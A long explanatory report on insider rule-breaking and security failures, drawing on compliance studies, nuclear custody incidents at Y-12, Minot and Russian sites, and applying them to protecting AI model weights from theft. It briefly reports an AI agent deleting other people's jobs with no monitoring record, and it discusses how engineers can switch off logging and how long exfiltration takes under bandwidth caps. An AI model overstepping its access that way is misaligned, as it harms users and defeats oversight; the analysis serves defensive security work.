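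Over the ten days, 67% of participants reported failing to follow a security policy fully at least once. On average, participants did so in one of every 20 job tasks. These two figures suggest that some people broke rules much more often than others. If everyone had the same 5% chance of a breach on each task, someone who did 50 tasks would have about an 8% chance of breaking no rule (0.95^50), yet 33% of participants reported no breach. Some of that 33% may have broken a rule without noticing or reporting it. If the breaches are concentrated among a few people, a developer may benefit more from finding out what is different about their work than from retraining everyone.

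In 85% of the cases in which participants knowingly broke a rule, they said they wanted to do their job better, get something they needed, or help someone else work. Helping a colleague motivated about 18% of violations. Ding's intern would belong in this group. Participants reported wanting to cause harm in 3% of violations.

The 3% figure is the least reliable of these, because a saboteur has good reason not to confess in a survey. It also may not reassure a company that could lose its most valuable asset in a single theft. The figures for workarounds are more believable, since people have less reason to invent breaches than to hide them. But respondents may still describe a lazy shortcut as an effort to get work done. Posey and Shoss acknowledge that the survey also could not count breaches that people did not know they had committed.

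People were substantially more likely to break rules knowingly on days when they felt more stressed. This link across days is more informative than a comparison of calm and anxious people, who may differ in many other ways. It does not prove that stress caused the breaches, because a deadline could both raise stress and give someone a reason to skip a rule.

Security itself was one source of stress. Participants broke rules more often when they worried that compliance would take extra time or make them feel constantly monitored. RAND's advice to tell staff that the company monitors their use of weights could therefore make honest employees who feel watched less willing to follow other rules. The effect may be weaker in an office than it was for people working at home during a pandemic, because monitoring can feel more intrusive at home.

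### Excuses and intentions

Most people who break a rule to meet a deadline do not think of themselves as dishonest. Criminologists explain this with neutralisation theory, which holds that people who generally accept a rule can break it without much guilt if they have an excuse ready. *Neutralization* (Siponen and Vance, 2010) tested the theory on security policies. Vance later led the phone experiment in which students gradually stopped rejecting forbidden apps.

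To choose realistic cases, Siponen and Vance asked security specialists in Finnish organisations to name the most common and significant violations. In answers from 54 specialists, unlocked workstations came up 24 times, shared passwords 14 times, and disabled security settings 13 times. The researchers then wrote scenarios about such violations. In one, a manager copies a customer database to an unencrypted memory stick so that he can work while travelling. Respondents rated how likely they were to do the same and how far they agreed with various excuses.

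The table shows how strongly each set of answers correlated with the stated intention to break the rule. A correlation of 1 means that two ratings rise together perfectly, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises.

| Answers about | Typical statement, in short | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|
| Higher loyalties | A breach is all right if it gets the job done | 0.66 |
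| Necessity | A breach is all right under a tight deadline | 0.57 |
| The ledger | My hard work makes up for an occasional breach | 0.55 |
| No injury | A breach is all right if it does no harm | 0.53 |
| Bad rules | Breaking an unreasonable rule is less wrong | 0.45 |
| No responsibility | A breach is all right if you don't understand the policy | 0.34 |
| Informal sanctions | I would lose my colleagues' respect | −0.30 |
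| Formal sanctions | The company would reprimand me | −0.28 |
| Shame | I would be ashamed if others knew | −0.26 |

Agreement that a breach is acceptable if it gets the job done accounts for about 44% of the differences in people's intention to break the rules, while fear of formal sanctions accounts for about 8%. These percentages are squared correlations. The small share for sanctions fits poorly with deterrence theory, which holds that fear of punishment discourages violations.

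However, the first figure may be weak evidence about causes. Someone who agrees that it is all right to break a security rule to get the job done has nearly answered the question about Pekka. The scenario also suits this excuse, because Pekka expects the copy to save the company time and money. The excuses overlapped heavily, with a correlation of 0.77 between loyalty and necessity, so the order of the table is a poor guide to which excuse a company should try to counter first.

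People may also explain their breaches differently when nobody gives them a list of excuses. Vestman (2020), supervised by Siponen at the University of Jyväskylä, found that employees do not necessarily justify breaches with the excuses in neutralisation theory. An excuse can also be correct, so if a researcher complains that an approved server is too slow to use, the company should test the server before treating the complaint as a rationalisation.

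Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot (2019) wrote in *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* that competing theories and inconsistent findings had made it hard to understand what drives compliance. Their meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of many studies, drew on 95 papers containing 401 variables that researchers had used to explain compliance. Combining surveys in this way reduces the effect of chance but does not correct an error they share, so if most of them measure what people intend to do rather than what they do, the combined result does too.

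Stated intention is a weak substitute for observed behaviour because people state it with the rule in front of them and no work waiting. Most of the students in Vance's phone experiment would presumably have said on the first day that they intended to comply, and meant it, but many were breaking the rule three weeks later.

An excuse can predict what people say they would do much better than it predicts what they do. Suppose an excuse correlates at 0.66 with intention, intention correlates at 0.5 with behaviour, and the excuse affects behaviour only through intention. The excuse then correlates at 0.33 with behaviour, so it accounts for about 11% of the differences in what people do, compared with 44% of the differences in what they say they would do. The 0.5 is invented, and the real figure could be much lower for rare acts such as copying weights.

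Vance's (2010) dissertation, *Why do employees violate IS security policies?*, tested neutralisation and two other theories in surveys of 1,423 professionals from seven organisations. Several factors strongly predicted the *intention* to break a rule. Even with a sample this large, finding out whether the same people went on to break one would require logs, observation or an experiment.

### Trials of training

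The largest experiments on staff behaviour test whether training stops people from falling for phishing. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. They studied the annual security course and embedded training, which shows people a lesson as soon as they fall for a fake message. According to the technology news site Slashdot, they randomly divided staff into five groups, each of which saw something different after falling for a message.

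Neither annual nor embedded training helped much. Employees who had recently completed the annual course were not significantly less likely to fall for a phishing message than those who had not, as TD Magazine's *Cybersecurity Training Proves Ineffective* (2026) also reported. Embedded training reduced failures by only 1.7% on average. The researchers presented that figure at a security conference, and Witts reported it in *Phishing Training Falls Short*.

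Even if that means 1.7 percentage points, the more generous reading, it would make little difference to a team that guards weights. If 50 people have access and each has a 10% chance of falling for a well-made message, the chance that at least one does is 99.5%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance of at least one failure is still 98.7%.

The content of a phishing message affected click rates far more than training did. HR Dive reported that 1.8% of staff clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. A company could therefore make its training look successful by sending tests that were easier to recognize each year. A low click rate at an AI developer would be hard to interpret without a description of the messages, since researchers who ignore a clumsy request for a password might still open a note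 about next month's computing allocation.

Ho and colleagues recommended putting more effort into technical protections, such as two-factor login and password managers that work only on the correct website. The hardware keys on Anthropic's list are another such protection.

Another large trial found signs that phishing training can backfire. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), some employees who fell for a simulated phishing message were sent to a voluntary training page, which a specialised company had designed according to established guidelines. Among employees who got this training, 801 fell for two or more messages, compared with 647 among those who did not. The researchers concluded that this way of delivering training did not work and might make people more susceptible.

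Other results are more encouraging. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews earlier trials, including one in which Jensen and others assigned 355 university students and staff to mindfulness training, training in rules, or no training. Mindfulness training made people less susceptible to phishing than either alternative. The trial was much smaller than the one at UC San Diego Health, which had 19,500 participants, and it took place at a university rather than a hospital, but the result leaves open the possibility that a different kind of training works better than the usual courses.

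These trials do not directly test whether training prevents workarounds, because falling for a phishing message is carelessness. There is little reason to expect training to work better against workarounds. A course can teach employees a rule they did not know, but the people in Posey and Shoss's diary study often broke rules they knew because compliance got in the way of their work. Training managers might be more useful, since the managers in the multinational company had influence over access but no training.

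### How much applies to AI researchers

No AI developer appears to have published a survey of how well staff with access to frontier model weights follow security rules. Any estimate for these staff has to come from studies of office workers, clinicians and others whose jobs differ from theirs. Applying the diary study's rate of one breach in 20 tasks to them would be a mistake, because the rules were different and many of those tasks probably involved nothing as sensitive as weights.

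The finding most likely to apply to AI labs is that people break rules to get work done. Studies using two different methods found this in a multinational company, in hospitals and among remote workers in many industries. AI researchers also face deadlines, and some want to use software that RAND's hardened interfaces would not allow. Will DePue's remark about AI leaders and velocity suggests that some researchers feel pressure from above to work quickly. If line managers feel the same pressure, they may tolerate workarounds, as managers did in the study by Kirlappos and colleagues.

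AI researchers have more bargaining power than most of those employees. A developer may hesitate to dismiss someone a competitor would quickly hire, which makes formal penalties less credible. But powerful employees can also get a rule changed. The multinational company's staff felt that nobody listened to them, so they made their own arrangements. A senior AI researcher may be able to get an official exemption, which leaves a record that security staff can review. However, the exemption may leave the weights less protected, and others may ask for the same treatment.

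The effect of a habit of openness is harder to predict. Many AI researchers are used to sharing code and results, and may regard secrecy as unreasonable. In Siponen and Vance's survey, people who thought it less wrong to break an unreasonable rule were more willing to break one. However, a researcher who favours publishing methods can still want to keep weights secret, particularly if they worry about misuse.

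Technical skill probably makes workarounds easier to build and harder to detect. An engineer can write a script that keeps sessions open for a whole team, whereas a clinician needs a foam cup or a junior colleague to keep one open. When staff modify shared internal tools, as some reportedly did at OpenAI, they can also weaken a control for users who do not know about the change.

A developer could run its own diary study, but anonymity would be difficult. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, at most 20 people may copy weights, and respondents in such a small group could reasonably fear that managers would recognise their answers. Asking which rule took the most time that week would be safer than asking who broke one. Security staff could then search the logs for signs that people were working around the rules named most often, such as shared sessions or unapproved copies.

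## The record of nuclear security

Nuclear custody (the guarding, counting and handling of nuclear weapons and weapons-usable material) has a much longer public record than the protection of model weights. Its staff work under stricter rules than most office workers and clinicians, and know that a single theft could be catastrophic. In the United States, the Department of Energy (DOE) owns the laboratories and factories that develop and build nuclear weapons, and contractors run them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the department, oversees the eight main sites. The armed forces look after the weapons they receive.

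### The custody rules

Operators count warheads and sealed containers one by one. They weigh and analyse material that comes as powder, liquid or scrap, and compare the results with their records. These measurements are never exact. If a plant processes 1,000 kilograms of uranium a year and its measurements can be off by 0.5%, a gap of 5 kilograms between the records and the measured stock may be only measurement error.

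In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted longtime employee at a Russian plant in Podolsk, gradually stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan describe the case in their guide for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and write that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the thefts whose circumstances are unknown, someone took bulk material without anybody noticing.

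Seals are supposed to show whether anyone has opened a container between counts. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of seal in common use, which found that all of them could be defeated without the usual inspection detecting it. Defeating a seal took about five minutes on average, with materials from a hardware store. Some sophisticated seals did worse than simple ones when used as they are in the field.

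Two-person control in nuclear custody is more demanding than a second approval on a form, because the second person watches the work being done. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes the rule for sensitive items such as nuclear explosives in *Nuclear Security* (2023). The authorised people responsible for an item must stay where they have an unobstructed view of each other or of the item.

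Armed guards respond to alarms, and at some sites they have worked for a different company from the plant's operator. In principle, this protects them from pressure from production managers who want a gate opened quickly. Sites test their guards with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack team raids the site and both sides use laser-tag equipment.

### The Human Reliability Program

DOE also screens people who work close to nuclear explosives or the most sensitive quantities of weapons-usable material. Its Human Reliability Program covers those who handle, guard or transport these items, and those who know the weak points in the protection of shipments. The regulation, *Human Reliability Program* (eCFR, Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, Part 712), defines reliability as a person's "ability to adhere to security and safety rules and regulations". DOE is therefore trying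 to judge in advance whether each employee will comply with the rules.

Everyone in the programme needs a high-level security clearance and a new certification every year, which depends on four reviews:

- The supervisor reports any worrying behaviour, such as recurring money trouble, unusual stress or breaches of security procedures.
- A physician examines the employee, and a psychologist conducts an interview. The employee also takes a psychological test on entry and every third year.
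- A manager weighs these results together with drug and alcohol tests, which come at random at least once every 12 months. Anyone who fails to appear within two hours of notice counts as having refused.
- A security specialist goes through the employee's personnel security file.

The rules also cover employees' private lives. People with nuclear explosive duties may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before scheduled work. Anyone off sick for five days in a row must see one of the programme's doctors or psychologists before returning to normal duties. Employees must report any condition that needs medication or treatment, and any sign that a certified colleague may be unreliable.

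These reporting duties depend on honesty, which the programme only partly rewards. Employees temporarily removed from sensitive work do not lose pay for that reason alone. But officials must resolve any doubt against the employee, and a judge on appeal may not consider evidence that the employee has reformed since losing certification. Employees who have begun to drink too much therefore have a reason to hide it, as do friends at work who want to protect them.

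Colleagues sometimes fail to report warning signs. Bunn and Sagan describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and was later arrested in Yemen for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He had called non-Muslim co-workers "infidels" and warned members of his union to look out if a holy war came. The rules required his co-workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of his fellow union members did. These commercial plants were outside the Human Reliability Program but had a similar reporting requirement.

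Even if everyone made these reports, they would have the same base-rate problem as alerts. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97% of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or colleague. But if 1 employee in 10,000 turns to sabotage and 10% of harmless employees do something worrying during the year, only about 1 in 1,000 of those who cause worry is a saboteur. The programme partly avoids this problem because a manager can move a doubtful employee to other work without deciding whether that person is dangerous. But it will also remove many people who would never have done harm. The regulation contains no figures on removals.

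The programme's legal basis, Part 712, has recently looked less secure. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May, would have made Part 712 expire after five years unless the department extended it. The department withdrew the rule after critical comments, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but a companion proposal with the same aim remains. Separately, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes fewer random drug tests for most employees at commercial nuclear plants.

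### Tests and everyday rules at Y-12

Outsiders mostly learn how staff behave under nuclear security rules from inquiries, which usually follow a failure. Governments rarely disclose thefts that guards prevented, and may keep losses secret too. The public record is therefore good evidence of how nuclear controls fail, but it can't reliably show how often they do.

The fullest record concerns the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States stores highly enriched uranium. Until 2003, its guard contractor, Wackenhut, earned "outstanding" scores in security exercises and $2.2 million in bonuses. According to Bunn and Sagan, managers had told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target, how many would attack, and where a diversion would take place. The company swapped in its best-prepared guards and kept extra armed officers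 on standby. Several participants said that defenders had also disabled the sensors in their laser-tag gear so that hits would not register.

DOE's inspector general later summarised the findings more cautiously. Inspectors had confirmed that two guards improperly saw computer simulations of four test scenarios, which may have compromised the results. They had also received information about improper conduct in tests going back to the mid-1980s, so the wider account depends on what participants told them. The scores could affect the contractor's payment, which gave it a reason to undermine the government's best measure of whether the guards could do their job. An AI developer that paid bonuses for catching planted alerts would give its staff the same kind of reason to find out in advance which alerts were fake.

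Guards and other staff also broke more ordinary rules. A 2005 inspection at the Oak Ridge Reservation, which includes Y-12, found that guards spent about 40% less time on combat-readiness refresher training than the plan required. Some signed attendance sheets for training they had not received. Guards routinely worked more than 60 hours a week, the limit for safe operations, which may explain some of the missing training. In 2008, the inspector general reported that an employee of a neighbouring laboratory had brought a laptop into a restricted area at Y-12 without following the rules. Staff took six days to report it, and as many as 37 other laptops may have been brought in improperly.

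### The Y-12 break-in

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two other protesters, Greg Boertje-Obed and Michael Walli (Oak Ridge Today 2012), cut their way to the building at Y-12 that held enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They poured blood on its outside wall and beat it with a hammer. Y-12 had budgeted about $150 million for security that year.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that the sensors worked and the guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. By then, two of the protesters had come through the outermost fence and were cutting the next one. An officer inside the building, beside the point of entry, searched the area with a movable camera. Policy forbade this because an intruder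 can see where such a camera is pointing and stay out of its view. The camera showed the protesters breaching the barriers, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking out of the window or gun port. When officers heard the hammering, they assumed it came from maintenance workers.

The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle briefly, answering a phone call from a supervisor. He told investigators that he noticed the protesters only when they walked up and surrendered. He did not draw his weapon or secure the area, and he let them wander and take things out of their backpacks. When a supervisor arrived and told him to provide cover, he kept looking elsewhere. The supervisor secured the scene, and a lieutenant then locked down the protected area.

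A fixed camera covering the place where the protesters got in had been broken for about six months. Unlike the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, Y-12 did not class its cameras as critical, which allowed it to delay repairs. DOE required repairs of critical equipment to begin within 24 hours. A senior contractor official at Y-12 first said that staff had to repair such equipment within five to ten days, then acknowledged that this was only a goal. A feature of another security device was also not working, and nobody knew for how long, because the periodic tests checked only that the device was sending a signal. One officer said that this feature would have exposed the protesters before they cut the innermost fence.

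When equipment failed, the site relied on "compensatory measures", such as sending an officer to check each alarm. Bunn and Sagan report that a new detection system was meanwhile producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one. Each problem made the other worse. For example, if false alarms rose from 10 to 100 a night and each took a minute to check by camera, checking them all would take 100 minutes. If the cameras were broken and an officer had to spend 15 minutes on each alarm, it would take 25 hours of officers' time, which few sites could spare.

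This looks like the cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory. A senior NNSA security official told the inquiry that false alarms and too many compensatory measures may have made the guards complacent, but this was an opinion given after the event. The inquiry did not report how often guards had skipped alarms in earlier months, or whether they began skipping them when false alarms increased.

The guards also had an innocent explanation available, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026. They said that maintenance workers often appeared without warning, even at night. NNSA questioned this, but the office that supervised each shift confirmed that roofers and repair crews worked early in the morning, and added that the guards' company helped approve such work. The inspector general could not reconcile the two accounts. If the approvals never reached the officers on duty, the guards' assumption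 was at least understandable.

Managers had their own reasons for not acting. NNSA contracted separately with one company to run the sensors and cameras and another to employ the guards. The guards' employer had raised many concerns about an $85 million upgrade of the security equipment and recommended delaying parts of it. The project manager, who worked for the other contractor, treated many of these concerns as improvements to make later. The upgrade also took maintenance workers away from repairs. Federal officials said they could not press for repairs as long as a compensatory measure was in place, because NNSA had changed its oversight to rely more on the contractors.

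Federal and contractor officials received a daily list of faulty equipment but never worked out the combined effect of the faults. NNSA's favourable ratings of the site drew on the contractors' self-assessments. Two months before the break-in, a federal review correctly concluded that the alarm system was highly likely to detect intruders, but it did not test how the guards would respond.

### Repairs and a leaked test

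Within 24 hours of the break-in, Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical. It repaired the broken camera and the faulty feature, took steps to reduce false alarms, and began adding barriers around the building. One repaired camera failed again within days. The guards' company dropped plans to cut 70 jobs. NNSA demanded that the operator explain why it should keep its contract, and put the guards under that operator's control. This gave one company responsibility for both the alarms and the response, but ended the guards' independence from the people running the plant.

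A month after the break-in, a federal inspector found a copy of a guards' knowledge test in a patrol vehicle, the day before some guards were due to take it. The inspection team had to rewrite the test, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. Managers had distributed the questions and answers widely, including to officers who might have to take the test. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reported that investigators found no evidence of an intent to cheat but doubted the credibility of contractors who denied one. Even if nobody intended to cheat, staff were careless with the test only a month after an embarrassing security failure.

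By 2015 Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on security upgrades without producing the integrated system that NNSA had ordered. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an inspector general's audit in which managers and outside specialists judged that the new systems needed "extensive reengineering".

### Six warheads at Minot

The Air Force had a different kind of failure in 2007, when several people in a row skipped the same sort of check. On 29 August, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared 12 cruise missiles for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The missiles hung on two underwing bomber pylons, six on each. All were supposed to be unarmed, but the six on one pylon still had their nuclear warheads.

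Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that four groups should have checked what the missiles carried before take-off. The Air Force identified five procedural failures. According to the same magazine's *Misplaced Nukes*, the first came at about 8 a.m., when airmen in the weapons storage area did not examine all the pylons there. The last came the next morning, when an officer from the bomber's crew inspected only one of the aircraft's two pylons, the one with the harmless missiles.

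The bomber landed at Barksdale at 11.23 a.m., according to a U.S. Air Force timeline, and the warheads sat there unnoticed for another nine hours. A crew that came to collect the missiles followed its procedure and found them at about 8.40 p.m. For more than 36 hours, nobody had noticed that six nuclear warheads were missing, because nobody had done a count.

If each of the four groups had independently skipped its check once in every 20 transfers, all four would have skipped it on the same transfer only once in 160,000. Their failures were more likely connected by the shirking Sagan warned of, with each group trusting that an earlier one had looked. The crew at Barksdale had the same reason to trust its predecessors but checked anyway.

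The Air Force relieved several commanders of their posts and counted its entire stock of nuclear weapons, finding no other discrepancies. In *U.S. DOD Briefing on B-52 Munitions and the 'Bent Spear' Incident*, its spokesman, Newton (2007), called the flight an isolated incident and said that the procedures were sound. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force's investigators also blamed an "erosion of adherence to weapons-handling standards" at both bases. Such erosion takes time, so even if the flight was unique, checks had probably been skipped before. Most of those lapses would have done no harm because the missiles were the right ones.

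The Defense Science Board (2007), which advises the Pentagon, looked for systemic causes and made 16 recommendations. Larry Welch, the retired general who led its study, told the Senate that nuclear inspections had shrunk in scope until they no longer showed that units were ready, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. A base could therefore pass its inspections while its crews were losing the habit of checking every pylon.

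### Alarms and doors at Russian sites

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for security equipment at Russian nuclear sites, and American visitors could see how staff used it. In the mid-2000s, Bunn visited an institute where people leaving a vault of weapons-grade material had to pass two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian. Every Thursday, a neighbouring building that made medical isotopes released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so staff switched it off that day and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Every insider knew this, and a thief among them would have waited for a Thursday.

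The staff had a problem, because a detector that gives false alarms all day is useless. Searching people by hand on Thursdays or moving the isotope work would have been less convenient but would have kept the protection. Switching the detector off was easier, but it left a weekly gap that anyone could predict.

In 2001, American auditors visiting a Russian site photographed a security door that someone had propped wide open that day. People usually hide what they know to be a violation, and Bunn and Sagan infer that the staff saw nothing wrong with this.

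Such behaviour also occurred outside Russia. Bunn and Sagan write that guards in both countries have slept on duty, patrolled without ammunition, and turned off intrusion detectors when they grew tired of checking false alarms. Shift managers apparently withheld the ammunition to avoid an accidental shooting. Bunn and Sagan give no count of these cases, and the Russian ones date from a period when many sites were short of money.

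### Bunn and Sagan's ten lessons

Bunn and Sagan wrote their 2014 guide because people in nuclear security, unlike those in nuclear safety, had no regular way to learn from one another's failures. When a reactor has an accident, the operator analyses the cause and shares the result with others through international bodies. The guide fills part of the gap with cases from banks, armies and intelligence agencies.

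| Mistaken belief | One of the guide's cases |
|---|---|
| Serious insider problems happen only elsewhere | Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her in 1984 |
| Background checks solve the problem | Robbers took bank managers' families hostage in Northern Ireland |
| Someone will act on warning signs | US Army officers gave good reviews to Nidal Hasan, who later shot 13 people dead |
| Insiders do not conspire | A group tried to steal 18.5 kg of enriched uranium in Russia in 1998 |
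| One strong barrier is enough | A tester carried a radioactive sample past a detector three times out of five |
| Culture and grievances do not matter | Staff switched off a detector on Thursdays |
| Insiders do not know the defences | Robert Hanssen, a spy in the FBI, searched its database for his own name |
| People follow the security rules | Y-12 guards learned the details of mock attacks in advance |
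| Only malicious acts matter | A CIA director kept secrets on a computer connected to the internet |
| Prevention makes a response plan unnecessary | Japanese officials avoided drills for a nuclear accident caused by an earthquake |

The bank robbery shows that coercion can defeat two-person control even when both people are trustworthy. The vault opened only if two managers worked together, so the robbers forced both to help by holding their families hostage, and took £26 million. A court later acquitted one manager of having helped them willingly.

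Bunn and Sagan blame rule-breaking on incentives more than character. Security procedures take time away from work that leads to a promotion, and managers may ask staff to bend a rule to meet a deadline. They recommend removing rules that achieve little, since staff who encounter one senseless rule may start treating the others as optional. They cite an estimate that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. The estimate comes from a security specialist known for his satirical maxims and is best read as an informed complaint.

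Bunn and Sagan also say that staff do not routinely violate security procedures at nuclear power plants. They give no figures, but the statement helps balance a guide made up entirely of disasters. A collection of failures can prove that a belief is unsafe, since one guard who kills a prime minister is enough to show that guards are not always loyal, but it cannot show which of the ten mistakes is most common or which remedy would prevent the most harm.

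Bunn and Sagan's main advice is to test security instead of assuming it works, which they admit is hard. A realistic mock theft could get the tester shot, and guards who know a test is coming will behave better than usual. Investigations also sometimes fail to explain damage. In 2012 someone apparently put engine coolant into the oil of an emergency generator at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, which would have made the generator fail when needed. The company's investigation found evidence of possible tampering, and Bunn and Sagan treat the case as apparent sabotage by an insider.

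### The Energy Department's insider threat programme

In addition to the Human Reliability Program, DOE set up a department-wide Insider Threat Program in 2014 to bring together information about employees, contractors and visitors. More than eight years later, GAO found that the department had still not carried out seven required measures, although independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations. The department did not formally track its responses to them. It had also divided the program between its security and counterintelligence offices, which reported separately to the Secretary of Energy.

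Some of the gaps were basic. The department did not ensure that employees learned to recognise and report possible insider threats. Defense One's *Unmonitored Networks Put US Nuclear Arsenal at Risk* (2023) reported that it also did not know how many stand-alone classified networks it had, so it could not fully monitor what people did on them. This resembles Anthropic's failure to log an employee on a sensitive cluster, although Anthropic eventually identified the employee.

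GAO also gave a rare count of everyday lapses. The programme recorded about 250 insider incidents in 2017, most of them unintentional, according to Fox News. About 100 were serious, including people sending classified information over unclassified systems or leaving security areas unattended. The department and its contractors employed more than 133,000 people in 2022. If the workforce was about that size in 2017, the programme recorded roughly one incident for every 530 people.

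That rate is far too low to measure compliance. In Posey and Shoss's diary study, 67% of remote workers admitted breaking a security rule within ten working days. If DOE's staff were a hundred times less likely to break one, about 890 of them would still do so every two weeks, more than three times the incidents recorded in the whole year. The comparison is rough, because the diary study included trivial breaches and the department probably counted only those serious enough to report. But a programme that did not make sure staff knew how to report would also record few incidents, however staff behaved.

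In December 2024 the department issued a revised order that put the centre for analysing insider threats under the programme's senior official and set out contractors' duties more clearly. The order gives local working groups at each site 14 detailed duties, where the old one gave them four vague ones. By May 2026, GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations and considered the other two partly addressed. One of those two is for the department to track what reviewers tell it to fix.

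Most of the closures are based on the wording of the new order. For example, GAO closed a recommendation to identify the programme's resources because the order directs the heads of each part of the department to do so. In March 2026, GAO was still waiting to see whether the programme had received any additional resources.

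## How software access differs from nuclear custody

Nuclear custody relies on an object being in only one place at a time. If someone takes a sealed container out of a vault, the next count will be one short, even if no guard noticed the theft. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so a developer that counts its copies will find them all present. The developer can search its own network for stray copies, but that search will not find copies on a thief's server.

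The table compares nuclear items with weights on this and other points. The last column names whichever is easier to protect in that respect.

| | Nuclear custody | Model weights | Easier to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a theft | A count can reveal a missing item | The original stays in place | Nuclear items |
| Use | Staff handle items on planned occasions | People and automated jobs use weights all day | Nuclear items |
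| Power over monitoring | Staff can switch off a sensor at one door | Engineers may be able to change the monitoring everywhere | Nuclear items |
| Pace of change | Buildings and procedures last for years | Code and tools change daily | Nuclear items, though software is quicker to repair |
| After a theft | The authorities may recover the material | Nobody can be sure of deleting every copy | Nuclear items |
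| Records | Partly what guards remember | Software can log every access | Weights |
| Removal | A small object can leave in a pocket or a car | Terabytes have to pass through a network | Weights |
| Enforcement | Usually a person has to watch or inspect | Software can refuse a forbidden action | Weights |
| Testing | A realistic mock theft could get someone shot | A program can attempt a theft every night | Weights |

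### Constant use

Staff handle nuclear items at planned times. At Minot, four groups each had a set time to check the missiles, but they did not do the checks properly. Two authorised people can watch each other throughout a job because the job ends. Work with weights rarely ends, since customers expect a model to answer at any hour. RAND considered this need for availability a difficult constraint on how far a developer can isolate its weights.

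In the earlier example, people and automated jobs accessed the weights 26 million times a year. Having a colleague watch each access for one minute would take about 430,000 hours a year, the full-time work of more than 200 people.

But most uses of weights do not require full read access, as RAND pointed out. When a customer asks a question, the servers run it through the weights and return text without exposing the weights themselves. If only 1 in 10,000 accesses in the example needed the raw file, that would be 2,600 a year, or 10 per working day, few enough that a second person could reasonably attend each one. By sending all other work through hardened interfaces, a developer can make access to the raw file more like the planned occasions of nuclear work.

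### Engineers who run their own monitoring

Nuclear staff also disable their monitoring, as the Russian institute did with its radiation detector every Thursday, but that left a gap at one exit, where a visitor could notice it. An engineer working from home may change a logging rule on every server at once and restore it an hour later. The engineer may not intend any harm. A single setting switched off both Anthropic's biological weapon filters and their log for eleven months.

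Some nuclear sites employ guards through a separate company. Similarly, a developer could have one team run the cluster and another hold the logs, with neither able to alter the other's systems. RAND's benchmarks include monitoring systems that most employees cannot access. A later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared 126 of RAND's measures with five existing sets of security guidance and found no detailed standard for such monitoring. Other measures without detailed standards included monitoring how people and programs interact with weights, and having testers try to steal the weights.

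Frequent changes to code and tools can also accidentally break a control. If a team starts using a new storage service and nobody adds it to the list of monitored destinations, the old monitoring will keep running but raise no alerts about transfers there. Nuclear and chemical sites change more slowly, but their rules are also slow to change. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the US government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

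Software is usually quicker to fix. Y-12 left a camera broken for about six months, while Anthropic shut off the contractors' access to its models within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

### Logs and tests

After the Y-12 break-in, the inspector general could not reconcile two accounts of whether maintenance crews turned up at night without warning. A record of who approved each visit would have shown which account was right. Google, by contrast, searched its logs for what Ding had uploaded more than a year earlier and found 1,255 documents. Complete logs let a developer investigate a suspicion long after the people involved have forgotten the details.

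Access logs are complete only if they cover everyone, and Anthropic had no monitoring record of the agent that deleted other people's jobs. A borrowed login also puts the wrong name in the log, whereas a nuclear guard who knows the staff by sight would be harder to fool.

A clearer advantage is that developers can test software controls every night, which nuclear sites can rarely do with theirs. A developer can fill a dummy file with random numbers, have a program try to move it out of the network, and check whether the transfer is blocked and an alert appears. These tests cover the software but not the analysts who respond to alerts. Testing the analysts still requires planted alerts.

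### How long a theft takes

Weights are easiest to protect while they are being transferred, because the file is so large. If an egress limit (the bandwidth cap on Anthropic's list) allowed 1 gigabyte an hour, a 2-terabyte file would take 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, to transfer out. The limit would force a thief to take the weights gradually, as Leonid Smirnov chose to do with his 1.5 kilograms of uranium.

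The table shows how much of a file a thief would have taken after eleven days, the time OpenAI took to detect the activity of July 2026. The last row assumes that the thief first shrinks the file to a quarter of its size by storing each number less precisely, which usually leaves the model somewhat worse but still usable.

| File and cap | Time to leave | Share gone after 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes at 1 gigabyte an hour | 83 days | 13% |
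| 2 terabytes at 10 gigabytes an hour | 8 days | All |
| 2 terabytes at 100 gigabytes an hour | 20 hours | All |
| 500 gigabytes at 1 gigabyte an hour | 21 days | 53% |

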